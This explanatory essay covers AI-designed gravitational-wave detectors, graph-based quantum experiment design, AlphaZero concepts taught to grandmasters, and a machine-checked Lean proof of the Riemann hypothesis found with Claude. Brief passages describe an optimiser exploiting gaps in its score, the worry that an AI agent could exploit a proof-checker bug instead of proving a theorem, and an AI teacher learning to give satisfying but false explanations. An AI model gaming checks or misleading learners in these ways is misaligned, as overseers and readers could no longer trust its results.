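A gravitational wave is a ripple in space-time, produced, for example, when two black holes collide. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected one in 2015, has two detectors, each with two 4-kilometre arms at right angles. A partly transparent mirror, called a beamsplitter, divides a laser beam between the arms, and other mirrors send the two beams back to meet again. If the arms stay the same length, the light waves cancel at the output. If a gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer than the other, they no longer cancel completely and a little light gets through. An instrument that compares distances this way is called an interferometer.

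Strain is the change in the length of a detector's arm divided by that length. A strain of one part in 10²¹ changes a 4-kilometre arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Noise can hide such a small change. The ground shakes, heat makes the mirror coatings vibrate, and photons arrive irregularly and push on the mirrors. A detector's sensitivity depends on how strongly its output responds to a wave compared with this noise.

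### How the search works

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) estimates how many detector layouts are possible. With one laser and two light detectors, there are 3,420 layouts for three mirrors or beamsplitters, 2.6 million for five, and more than a billion for eight. Many of these would perform equally well or be useless, but people have tried very few of them.

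There are too many possible layouts to try one at a time, and a program can't improve a layout in small steps if each mirror is either there or not. Krenn and his co-authors therefore built a template, a grid of cells in which each beamsplitter has a mirror on all four sides. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through is effectively absent, so the program can turn one layout into another by gradually changing numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers, including the mirrors' transparency and mass and the distances between them.

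The search program, Urania, starts with thousands of versions of the template, many with random settings. A thousand copies of an optimiser run in parallel. Each picks a version, usually one of the better ones, and adjusts its settings in whatever direction improves the score. Other routines remove parts that have no effect. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

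The score comes from Finesse, an open-source interferometer simulator that calculates a design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. The physicists subtract points for laser power that would damage the components. When they used fewer frequencies, Urania produced designs that would have scored very well but missed most real signals, because their sensitivity had very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies.

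### The calculated gains

The physicists compared the designs with LIGO Voyager, a proposed successor to the current detectors. They first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so any further gain had to come from a different layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Mergers of black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
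| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average gain across a range can be much smaller, such as 1.6 times for supernovae. But a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect events twice as far away in every direction, so it covers eight times the volume of space. An average gain of 4.1 times for neutron star mergers could therefore mean detecting nearly 70 times as many events.

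All these gains are calculated. Nobody has built any of the designs, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity page by Adhikari's group, which suggests testing the key physics with a prototype in a Caltech laboratory. The main comparison also left out thermal and seismic noise. When Krenn and colleagues calculated the thermal noise of their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with mirrors very close together, so they had to raise the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimise the designs again. The general-purpose detector would still need better mirror coatings to reach its full gain at low frequencies.

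Adhikari gives a more modest figure in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He says LIGO would have been 10 or 15% more sensitive all along if the search had been available when the observatory was being built. This comparison differs from the one with Voyager, but it is probably a better guide to how much such ideas would improve a working instrument.

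Physicists can check the calculations without Urania, by hand or with other software. These checks matter because Urania was rewarded for whatever Finesse calculated, even if it was wrong, and the narrow peaks show how readily Urania exploited a gap in the score.

### What half a year of analysis explained

Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis, the team could not understand the "underlying big picture". The physicists could compute what the designs would do but could not explain why they worked.

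Other accounts are more positive. In the 2023 paper, the team simplified three of the designs and identified the main mechanisms in each. One laser supplies both arms of LIGO, but in most of the designs the team examined, each arm has its own laser, and the beams meet at a beamsplitter in the corner. If the two lasers are exactly out of step and a mirror closes one of the two exits, the laser light cancels at the other exit while the signals from the arms reinforce each other.

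The supernova design sends its light past two 10-gram mirrors. The light pushes the mirrors, and their movement changes the light, so the system behaves like a spring. This amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise much less. Physicists already knew about optical springs, but not in this arrangement.

The general-purpose design puts an extra 3-kilometre loop between the arms and the output. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would have called the idea ridiculous if a student had proposed it. After months of work, his team realised that the loop probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

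These accounts are compatible if the team understood parts of a few designs but found no general principle behind them. A physicist who knows that a 10-gram mirror acts as a spring can follow the supernova design without knowing what the best detector for another frequency range would look like, or why Urania combined these parts and not others.

To gain even this partial understanding, the physicists had to simplify the neutron star design to a version with half the sensitivity of the original. The simpler detector would cover about an eighth of the volume of space, so it would detect only about an eighth as many events.

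### Entanglement by path identity

Krenn's earlier programs designed experiments with entangled photons, which share a quantum state even when they are far apart. It usually took weeks to work out why one of these designs succeeded, but this work led to the idea described in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in a journal the following year.

A laser shining through a suitable crystal occasionally produces a pair of photons. Suppose one of two crystals produces a pair. The first photon leaves on path a if it came from one crystal and on path c if it came from the other. The physicists line up the crystals so that the second photon leaves on path d either way. It is then impossible to tell from the second photon which crystal produced the pair, and the first photon is in a superposition, a quantum combination of being on path a and on path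 c.

The same trick can entangle four photons. Suppose crystal 1 sends its photon pairs along paths a and c, crystal 2 along b and d, crystal 3 along c and d, and crystal 4 along a and b. The physicists keep only the results with exactly one photon on each path.

| Crystals that produce a pair | Path a | Path b | Path c | Path d | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
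| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |

Each path receives one photon only when crystals 1 and 2 both produce a pair, or when crystals 3 and 4 both do. If crystals 1 and 2 produce horizontally polarised photons and crystals 3 and 4 produce vertically polarised ones, the four photons are either all horizontal or all vertical. They are entangled because nothing in the experiment reveals which.

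A reader can see this without calculating anything, by checking which crystals cover every path once, so the idea is intelligible in de Regt and Dieks's sense. The paper also extends it to photons with more than two alternatives and suggests it could work for other particles. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports a laboratory version.

### Theseus and readable designs

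Krenn and his colleagues then looked for a way to get understandable designs from the start. They adopted de Regt's idea that people understand a solution when they can use it in a new situation. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, a program that represents experiments as graphs. Each dot is a photon's path, and each line is a crystal that can send a pair of photons along the two paths it connects. The four-crystal experiment becomes a square, and the two combinations that work are its two pairs of opposite sides.

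Theseus adjusts the lines of a large graph until it produces the state the user wants, then removes every line that isn't needed. According to Krenn and Champion, people can usually understand what is left immediately. One problem was to entangle two photons so that detecting other photons would signal success. When Theseus solved it for particles with two possible states, the physicists recognised the structure and extended it to particles with more than two. They are describing their own program, but the extension is the kind of evidence de Regt's criterion requires.

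A graph doesn't always make a design obvious. Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, used a later program called PyTheus to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. The program's design looked so different from the standard method, which dated from 1993, that Krenn was convinced it was wrong, he told Quanta Magazine. The design was simpler and borrowed from another area of quantum optics. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed it, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found that it worked.

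Krenn's group has since moved from single designs to general rules. It trained a language model to write short Python programs that each produce the designs for a family of quantum states. A physicist enters the number of particles, and the program prints the layout. If the program has a loop that adds the same few crystals for each extra pair of photons, anyone who can read code can see the pattern, which might be hard to find in a single large design. The program still needs checking, since it could be right for four, six and eight photons but fail for ten.

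### Why the detectors were harder

The graphs helped because they come with a simple rule, that the chosen lines must touch every dot exactly once. A person can apply that rule by eye, and in many designs only the presence or absence of a line matters. Pruning does not explain the difference, because Urania also removed parts that had no effect.

A detector depends much more on exact values. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, the reflectivities of some beamsplitters would have to be accurate to about 0.1%. Each mirror affects both the signal and several kinds of noise, and these effects vary with frequency. A notation as useful for detectors as graphs are for photons would have to show all this at a glance, and such a notation may not exist.

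The problems also differed in what counted as success. A photon experiment either produces the desired state or doesn't, and the natural next case adds one more photon or one more alternative. A detector is only better or worse than another, so it is harder to tell which of its features belong to the idea and which are fine-tuning.

A machine's design might beat every human one because of many small interactions that no short principle sums up. Krenn and Champion argue that such a design must contain new ideas that people can learn, and there is some evidence for that in this case. The scores of Urania's designs stayed nearly flat for long periods and then jumped, as if the program had come across a distinct trick and then exploited it. If so, there should be separate tricks for people to find, even if their combination remains hard to explain.

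### Teaching chess grandmasters

Chess offers a cleaner test of whether experts can learn something from a machine that no person knows. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that its network nevertheless encodes many human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found only partial overlap in another strong chess network. The researchers could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%.

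In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher throughout the chosen line than along the worse ones.

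To find which of these concepts were useful for teaching, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions involving a given concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They kept the concept if the early version then did better on positions not used in the training, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce each remaining concept better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

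Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
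| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, solving an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls averaging 0.85 cannot give a standard error much below 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but it is less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest.

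It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept, though they think grandmasters are less likely to need such a prompt because they look for unobvious moves all the time. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped show whether the concepts were the reason the players improved.

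The researchers admit that they cannot say exactly what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned a skill that no one could put into words. They could apply it to new positions, which is a large part of understanding, but they could have taught it to other players only by showing them the same examples.

### AI teachers and human interpreters

Schut and colleagues found their concepts by looking inside the network. Krenn and Champion doubt that this is the best way for people to learn from machines, since people learn what a colleague knows by asking, not by examining the colleague's neurons. They therefore propose an AI teacher for science that would explain its own discoveries or those of other systems. It would answer questions, draw diagrams, run simulations, find more examples of the same idea and set exercises to test the student's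 understanding. Krenn and Champion had seen no practical work on such a system when they wrote their 2026 essay.

They compare the situation with Ted Chiang's story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in *Nature* in 2000. In the story, genetically modified "metahumans" are far more intelligent than ordinary people, and 25 years have passed since an ordinary human last submitted original research for publication. Some human scientists have left the field, and the others interpret the metahumans' work. Krenn seems to accept a similar role for physicists. Micah Hanks quotes him in The Debrief as saying that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done".

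Designs that nobody has interpreted could accumulate quickly. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to reduce the need for slow simulators such as Finesse. Faster searches will produce more designs, and analysing three of the first 50 or so took months.

Chiang's narrator is comforted that humans no smarter than the metahumans' critics invented the technology that made metahumans possible. This is a reason for pride, but it doesn't help anyone read the metahumans' papers. Krenn and Champion are less comfortable, and ask what would motivate scientists once they were being taught instead of exploring. For now, the physicists who interpret Urania's designs also chose its targets, built its template and defined its score, so they do far more than Chiang's interpreters.

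### True and merely satisfying explanations

An AI teacher could also be persuasive and wrong. If its developers trained it on students' ratings, it would learn to give explanations that feel clear, whether or not they were true. Exercises would catch this only if the answers came from another source, such as a simulator or an experiment, because a teacher that writes both the explanation and the exercises can make them agree.

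At very low frequencies, the noise in the designs behaves much as it does in a speed meter, a known type of detector that responds to the velocity of the mirrors instead of their position. Krenn and colleagues traced this resemblance to the optics near the output. When they removed those optics from their simulation, the rest responded like an ordinary LIGO-type interferometer. The unusual arrangement with two lasers therefore did not explain the resemblance, though a physicist who looked only at the noise could reasonably have called the new layout a speed meter.

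They tested their account of the supernova design in a similar way. If light pushing on the mirrors amplifies the signal, the amplification should disappear when the mirrors are too heavy to move. They gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass, and the amplification disappeared. The chess study has a similar case. AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The explanation is that the advanced pawn leaves the king exposed, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but loses if it hasn't.

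These tests require an explanation specific enough to predict what should change. Caltech Experimental Gravity attributes the general-purpose detector's gain to an effect that broadens the range of frequencies it can detect, while the paper attributes it mainly to the loop that reduces quantum noise at low frequencies. The two explanations may be partly compatible, and both sound plausible to a reader who can't do the calculation. The paper's explanation is better supported because it identifies two features that the loop should produce, and both appear in the simulation.

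Physicists could also test an explanation on designs that played no part in forming it. More than 50 of Urania's designs are public. A team could study half of them, write down the principle it thinks they share, and use it to sketch a detector for a frequency range that the search has never covered. The team could then use Finesse to compare the sketch with Voyager. If the principle is right, the sketch should outperform Voyager even before Urania optimizes it.

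## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Physicists can only simulate one of Urania's detectors until somebody builds it, but a computer can confirm a proof completely by checking every step. Several programs did so within two days. But Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

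### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 while studying prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any given number. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million.

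The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part is ½. A zero to the right of the line would mean larger errors in the prime count. If its real part were ¾, for example, the errors for primes up to x would eventually reach the scale of x^0.75 instead of x^0.5.

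Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 in the way the zeta function describes all primes. It does not cover the broader families of functions that mathematicians expect to follow the same pattern.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis earlier in 2026, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a smaller result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the successful attempt. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a comparable setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November.

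The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting each zero as many times as it repeats. If someone can construct a polynomial of degree 100 that has a fivefold zero at every solution of some equation, then the equation has at most 20 solutions. For a given degree, the limit is lower when the zeros repeat more times.

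Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using a long chain of theta lifts to imitate a repeated zero. A theta lift is an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, so about a thousand when X is a million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, explains the rest of the argument. The chains give an upper limit for certain sums over primes, and the limit holds throughout ranges of arbitrarily large numbers. A zero to the right of the line would conflict with that limit, so there are none. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so none of them are to the left either. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit.

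Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a conventional paper. The code fills 175,187 files and contains no comments. It is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to release it.

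Five days later, Luke Sernau, other colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the number theorist Michael Rubinstein reports checking both versions and finding no errors.

### How Lean checks a proof

People who write proofs in Lean usually use programs called tactics to search for the detailed steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules. It applies the same rules whether a person, a tactic or a language model found the step.

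Take the statement 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation that gives the next number, and it defines addition by two rules:

n + 0 = n

n + next(m) = next(n + m)

The kernel can apply the second rule twice, rewriting 2 + 2 as next(2 + 1) and then as next(next(2 + 0)). The first rule turns this into next(next(2)), which is 4. The kernel would reject any supposed proof that 2 + 2 = 5, because the two sides would never match.

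The steps in the Riemann proof are about as small as these. Its theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million definitions and smaller theorems, including those from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the exported proof takes up 62 gigabytes, but that one checker finished checking it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

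### What people still have to examine

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a list of questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The questions are whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, whether the code compiles without errors, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on every point. People wrote both Lean's rules and Buzzard's questions, so Claude met a human standard of proof, though a stricter one than most human authors have to meet.

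| What people examine | What could go wrong | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It says less than its author intended | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Definitions | "Zeta function" refers to something else | Two programs confirmed that the proof used Mathlib's definitions |
| Axioms | The proof assumes what it should prove | It uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
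| Kernel | A bug lets a false step through | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

A person needs to read the statement because a valid proof can establish the wrong thing. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes. A correct way to say this is that for every whole number n there is a number p such that p is greater than n *and* p is prime. Now suppose they write instead that for every n there is a number p such that *if* p is greater than n, then p is prime. This is trivially true because p can be 0. Zero is never greater than n, and in logic an "if" statement whose condition fails counts as true.

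The two versions differ by a single symbol in Lean's notation, but Lean would accept a one-line proof of the second, and that proof would show nothing about primes. The same mistake would make the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, provable in one line.

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes the trivial zeros and the point s = 1, where the function has no ordinary value. According to the contributor's note to mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*, the contributor added the statement "just for fun". That was years before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the wording to suit it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the theory behind the statement.

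The statements about L-functions deserve more scrutiny because they were new with the release. They cover zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that some L-functions also have zeros whose real part is exactly 0, so a statement that included 0 in the range would have been false.

A mistake in a definition can be harder to notice, because the theorem may look right. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean proof, with no gaps, that a certain condition was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The first reply quoted a comment in the code that called its zeta function a stub, or placeholder. Lean can correctly check a theorem about a placeholder, but the theorem may have nothing to do with the real zeta function.

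Bugs in Lean's kernel have become a more serious concern. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people found several in the kernel and in other checkers as AI models got better at finding bugs. Some worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of finding a difficult proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche and checkers written in other programming languages all accepted the Riemann proof, so a false step would have to get past all of them.

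Many other AI proofs have had less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof did not show whether the written proof was correct.

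### Reading 17 million lines

Suppose a person reads one line of code every five seconds, for eight hours a day.

| Version | Lines | Hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 23,600 | 2,950 |
| Shortened, readable edition | 300,000 | 417 | 52 |
| Shortened, compact edition | 76,000 | 106 | 13 |

At five seconds a line, reading the original proof would take eight years without a day off. The compact edition would take about two weeks, although five seconds is very optimistic for a dense line of code.

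Removing repetition can shorten a formal proof. Repeating a 40-line argument for each of 1,000 functions takes 40,000 lines, while proving a general version once and citing it 1,000 times takes only 1,040. This can also help a reader, because the general version shows what the 1,000 cases have in common. Other savings only pack more into each line, and the readable edition of the shortened proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

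The length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are. In August 2026, Claude took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic says ran to 13 million lines. Mathematicians had understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s, and the original was 129 pages long (Udinmwen, 2026). Another Lean project confirmed the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 100 million. Its proof was 240 million lines long, according to theHigherGeometer (2026), or 14 times as long as Alpöge's proof for all the zeros.

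### Why reading every line would not be enough

A person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true. Consider the formula for adding the first n whole numbers:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

A standard proof shows that the formula holds for n = 1, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Both steps are easy to check, but neither shows where the formula came from.

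Another proof starts with the numbers from 1 to n in a row and the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row makes half of that. Someone who sees this can also add 5 + 8 + 11 + … + 302, which the formula doesn't cover. There are 100 terms and each column adds up to 307, so the sum is half of 100 × 307, or 15,350. Being able to extend the method this way is understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense.

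Anyone who read all 17 million lines would have confirmed that each small step was valid, as the fastest checker did in minutes. To understand the proof, they would also have to know which few of its 819,000 theorems contain the main ideas, and which of those ideas would work on other problems.

### What mathematicians know about the ideas

Mathematicians so far have a fairly good outline of the proof but not a complete account. According to Torres, Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This breadth is one reason few people can follow the whole argument. Williams thinks it is too early to know whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

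Rubinstein's guide to the case of the zeta function is the most detailed exposition for human readers. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and by 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims in the language of classical number theory. It does not fully prove any of the thirteen, so a reader still needs the Lean code to follow the whole argument. But the claims are much easier to work on than the code, which is 17 million lines long.

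Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously. The 76,000-line version is evidence that it can at least be made shorter. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

A readable proof can still contain errors. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models reported problems in it.

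### Earlier proofs that no one could read in full

Since the 1970s, mathematicians have accepted proofs that nobody could read in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer checked each one.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already produced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005.

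The longest of these proofs is about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether there is a way to colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 their program showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

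In each of these examples, people devised the strategy and could explain it, and the computer worked through the cases. A mathematician could say in a few sentences why checking 2,000 arrangements settles the question for every map. People cannot yet explain parts of the Riemann proof, including the strategy for its hardest step.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that proofs that rely on a computer change what mathematics is. He wrote that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Nobody can do that with the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believe the unread part because they trust the computer, and that trust rests on experience, like trust in a laboratory instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem depends on a kind of experiment. He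 imagined mathematicians on Mars who accept results because a genius called Simon says he has verified them, and he asked how relying on a computer is different.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. A proof is a series of valid steps, whether or not anyone can survey it. People need to survey it only to check that the steps are valid, and a computer gives them another way to check. People already use paper to extend their memory, and they can make mistakes in long calculations by hand.

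Teller's reply seems right about whether a theorem is true, and Lean makes it stronger. Simon offers only his word, whereas Alpöge released every step, so anyone with a large enough computer can test the steps with their own checker. People can also study the kernel's rules, even though they cannot survey the proof. But mathematicians who cannot survey a proof still lose the chance to learn from it.

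### Thirty-two problems in six months

That loss matters more as such proofs become common. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that period was four. The ranking measures attention rather than difficulty, but the change is far too large for that to explain it.

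Counterexamples, which can settle a question without introducing a general idea, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Most of the new proofs may therefore contain methods worth learning. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave both the understanding and its uses to AI.

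### Why experiments are different

Lean can check only whether an empirical argument's conclusions follow from its assumptions. It could confirm the Tokyo agents' theorem about microwave pulses, but the agents needed an experiment to show that the spins in a real diamond behave as the theorem assumes. A formal record like Adam's can specify exactly what a robot measured, and a simulator can calculate how a detector should perform, but neither can establish that the instrument or the simulation is accurate.

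Checking what a statement means is just as important in the laboratory, as the dispute over A-Lab's "novel" compounds showed. But after scientists agree on a definition, they still have to find out what is in the powder. Checking a proof with ten programs can make it nearly certain that the steps are valid, but using ten programs to analyse the same ambiguous diffraction pattern adds no evidence about the powder.

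Before November 2026, mathematicians had calculated more than ten trillion zeros of the zeta function, and all of them were on the line. In an empirical science, a law with that record would count as extremely well confirmed. Mathematicians still wanted a proof, because a pattern can hold in every calculated case and fail for larger numbers. The logarithmic integral gives too many primes in every case that anyone has calculated directly, as it does for a million, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it gives too few for some larger numbers.

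## Whether people should rely on results nobody understands

Several independent checkers have confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, although nobody can yet explain all of it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, would call it verified but not understood. A finding is verified when it has passed a check that its field accepts, such as a replication or a formal proof, and understood when members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and challenge it.

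People have long relied on verified results they don't understand. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. The dispute about AI is over how much people should rely on such results, what they would lose by doing so, and what could replace understanding as a way to check the results.

### Hypotheses that people cannot follow

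In the 2026 version of their paper on closed-loop science, Zenil and colleagues expect AI systems to explore hypotheses that are too intricate for people or too foreign to their intuitions. Some of these "alien hypotheses" might fit all the evidence but use concepts that mean nothing to human scientists. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), Zenil says people may have to choose between limiting discovery to what humans can comprehend and letting machines enter "territories we cannot fully follow". Scientists who accept the second option would replace comprehension with instrumental trust, relying on a result because it works.

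Zenil and colleagues compare this to how Magnus Carlsen changed his chess style after studying AlphaZero's games. He advanced his edge pawns more aggressively and sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages. On their account, he adopted the program's goals without working out the reasons for them. The comparison makes instrumental trust look safer than it would be in science, because a chess player finds out within hours whether a plan has worked, while a new alloy in a bridge might take thirty years to fail.

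One objection is that no explanation can be permanently out of reach. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker cites the physicist David Deutsch's argument that brains and computers are equally universal, so people can understand anything a computer can, provided the universe is explicable at all. But this argument doesn't account for limits on time and memory. Even if people could understand any result in principle, they might be unable to follow a particular one in a lifetime.

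Zenil and colleagues themselves recommend a middle course, which they call graded autonomy. AI systems would work independently where data are plentiful and mistakes are cheap, and people would keep interpreting the results elsewhere. Language models could translate unfamiliar hypotheses into human terms. Whether such a partnership is faster than a machine alone depends on three quantities:

time for the team = human work + machine work + coordination

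Coordination includes the time people need to interpret the machine's findings. Suppose a machine would need 40 days alone, and five days of human judgement would cut its work to 20 days. The team would finish in 35 days if interpretation took 10, but would need 55 if it took 30. In the second case the machine would finish sooner alone, which gives a laboratory in a hurry a reason to leave people out.

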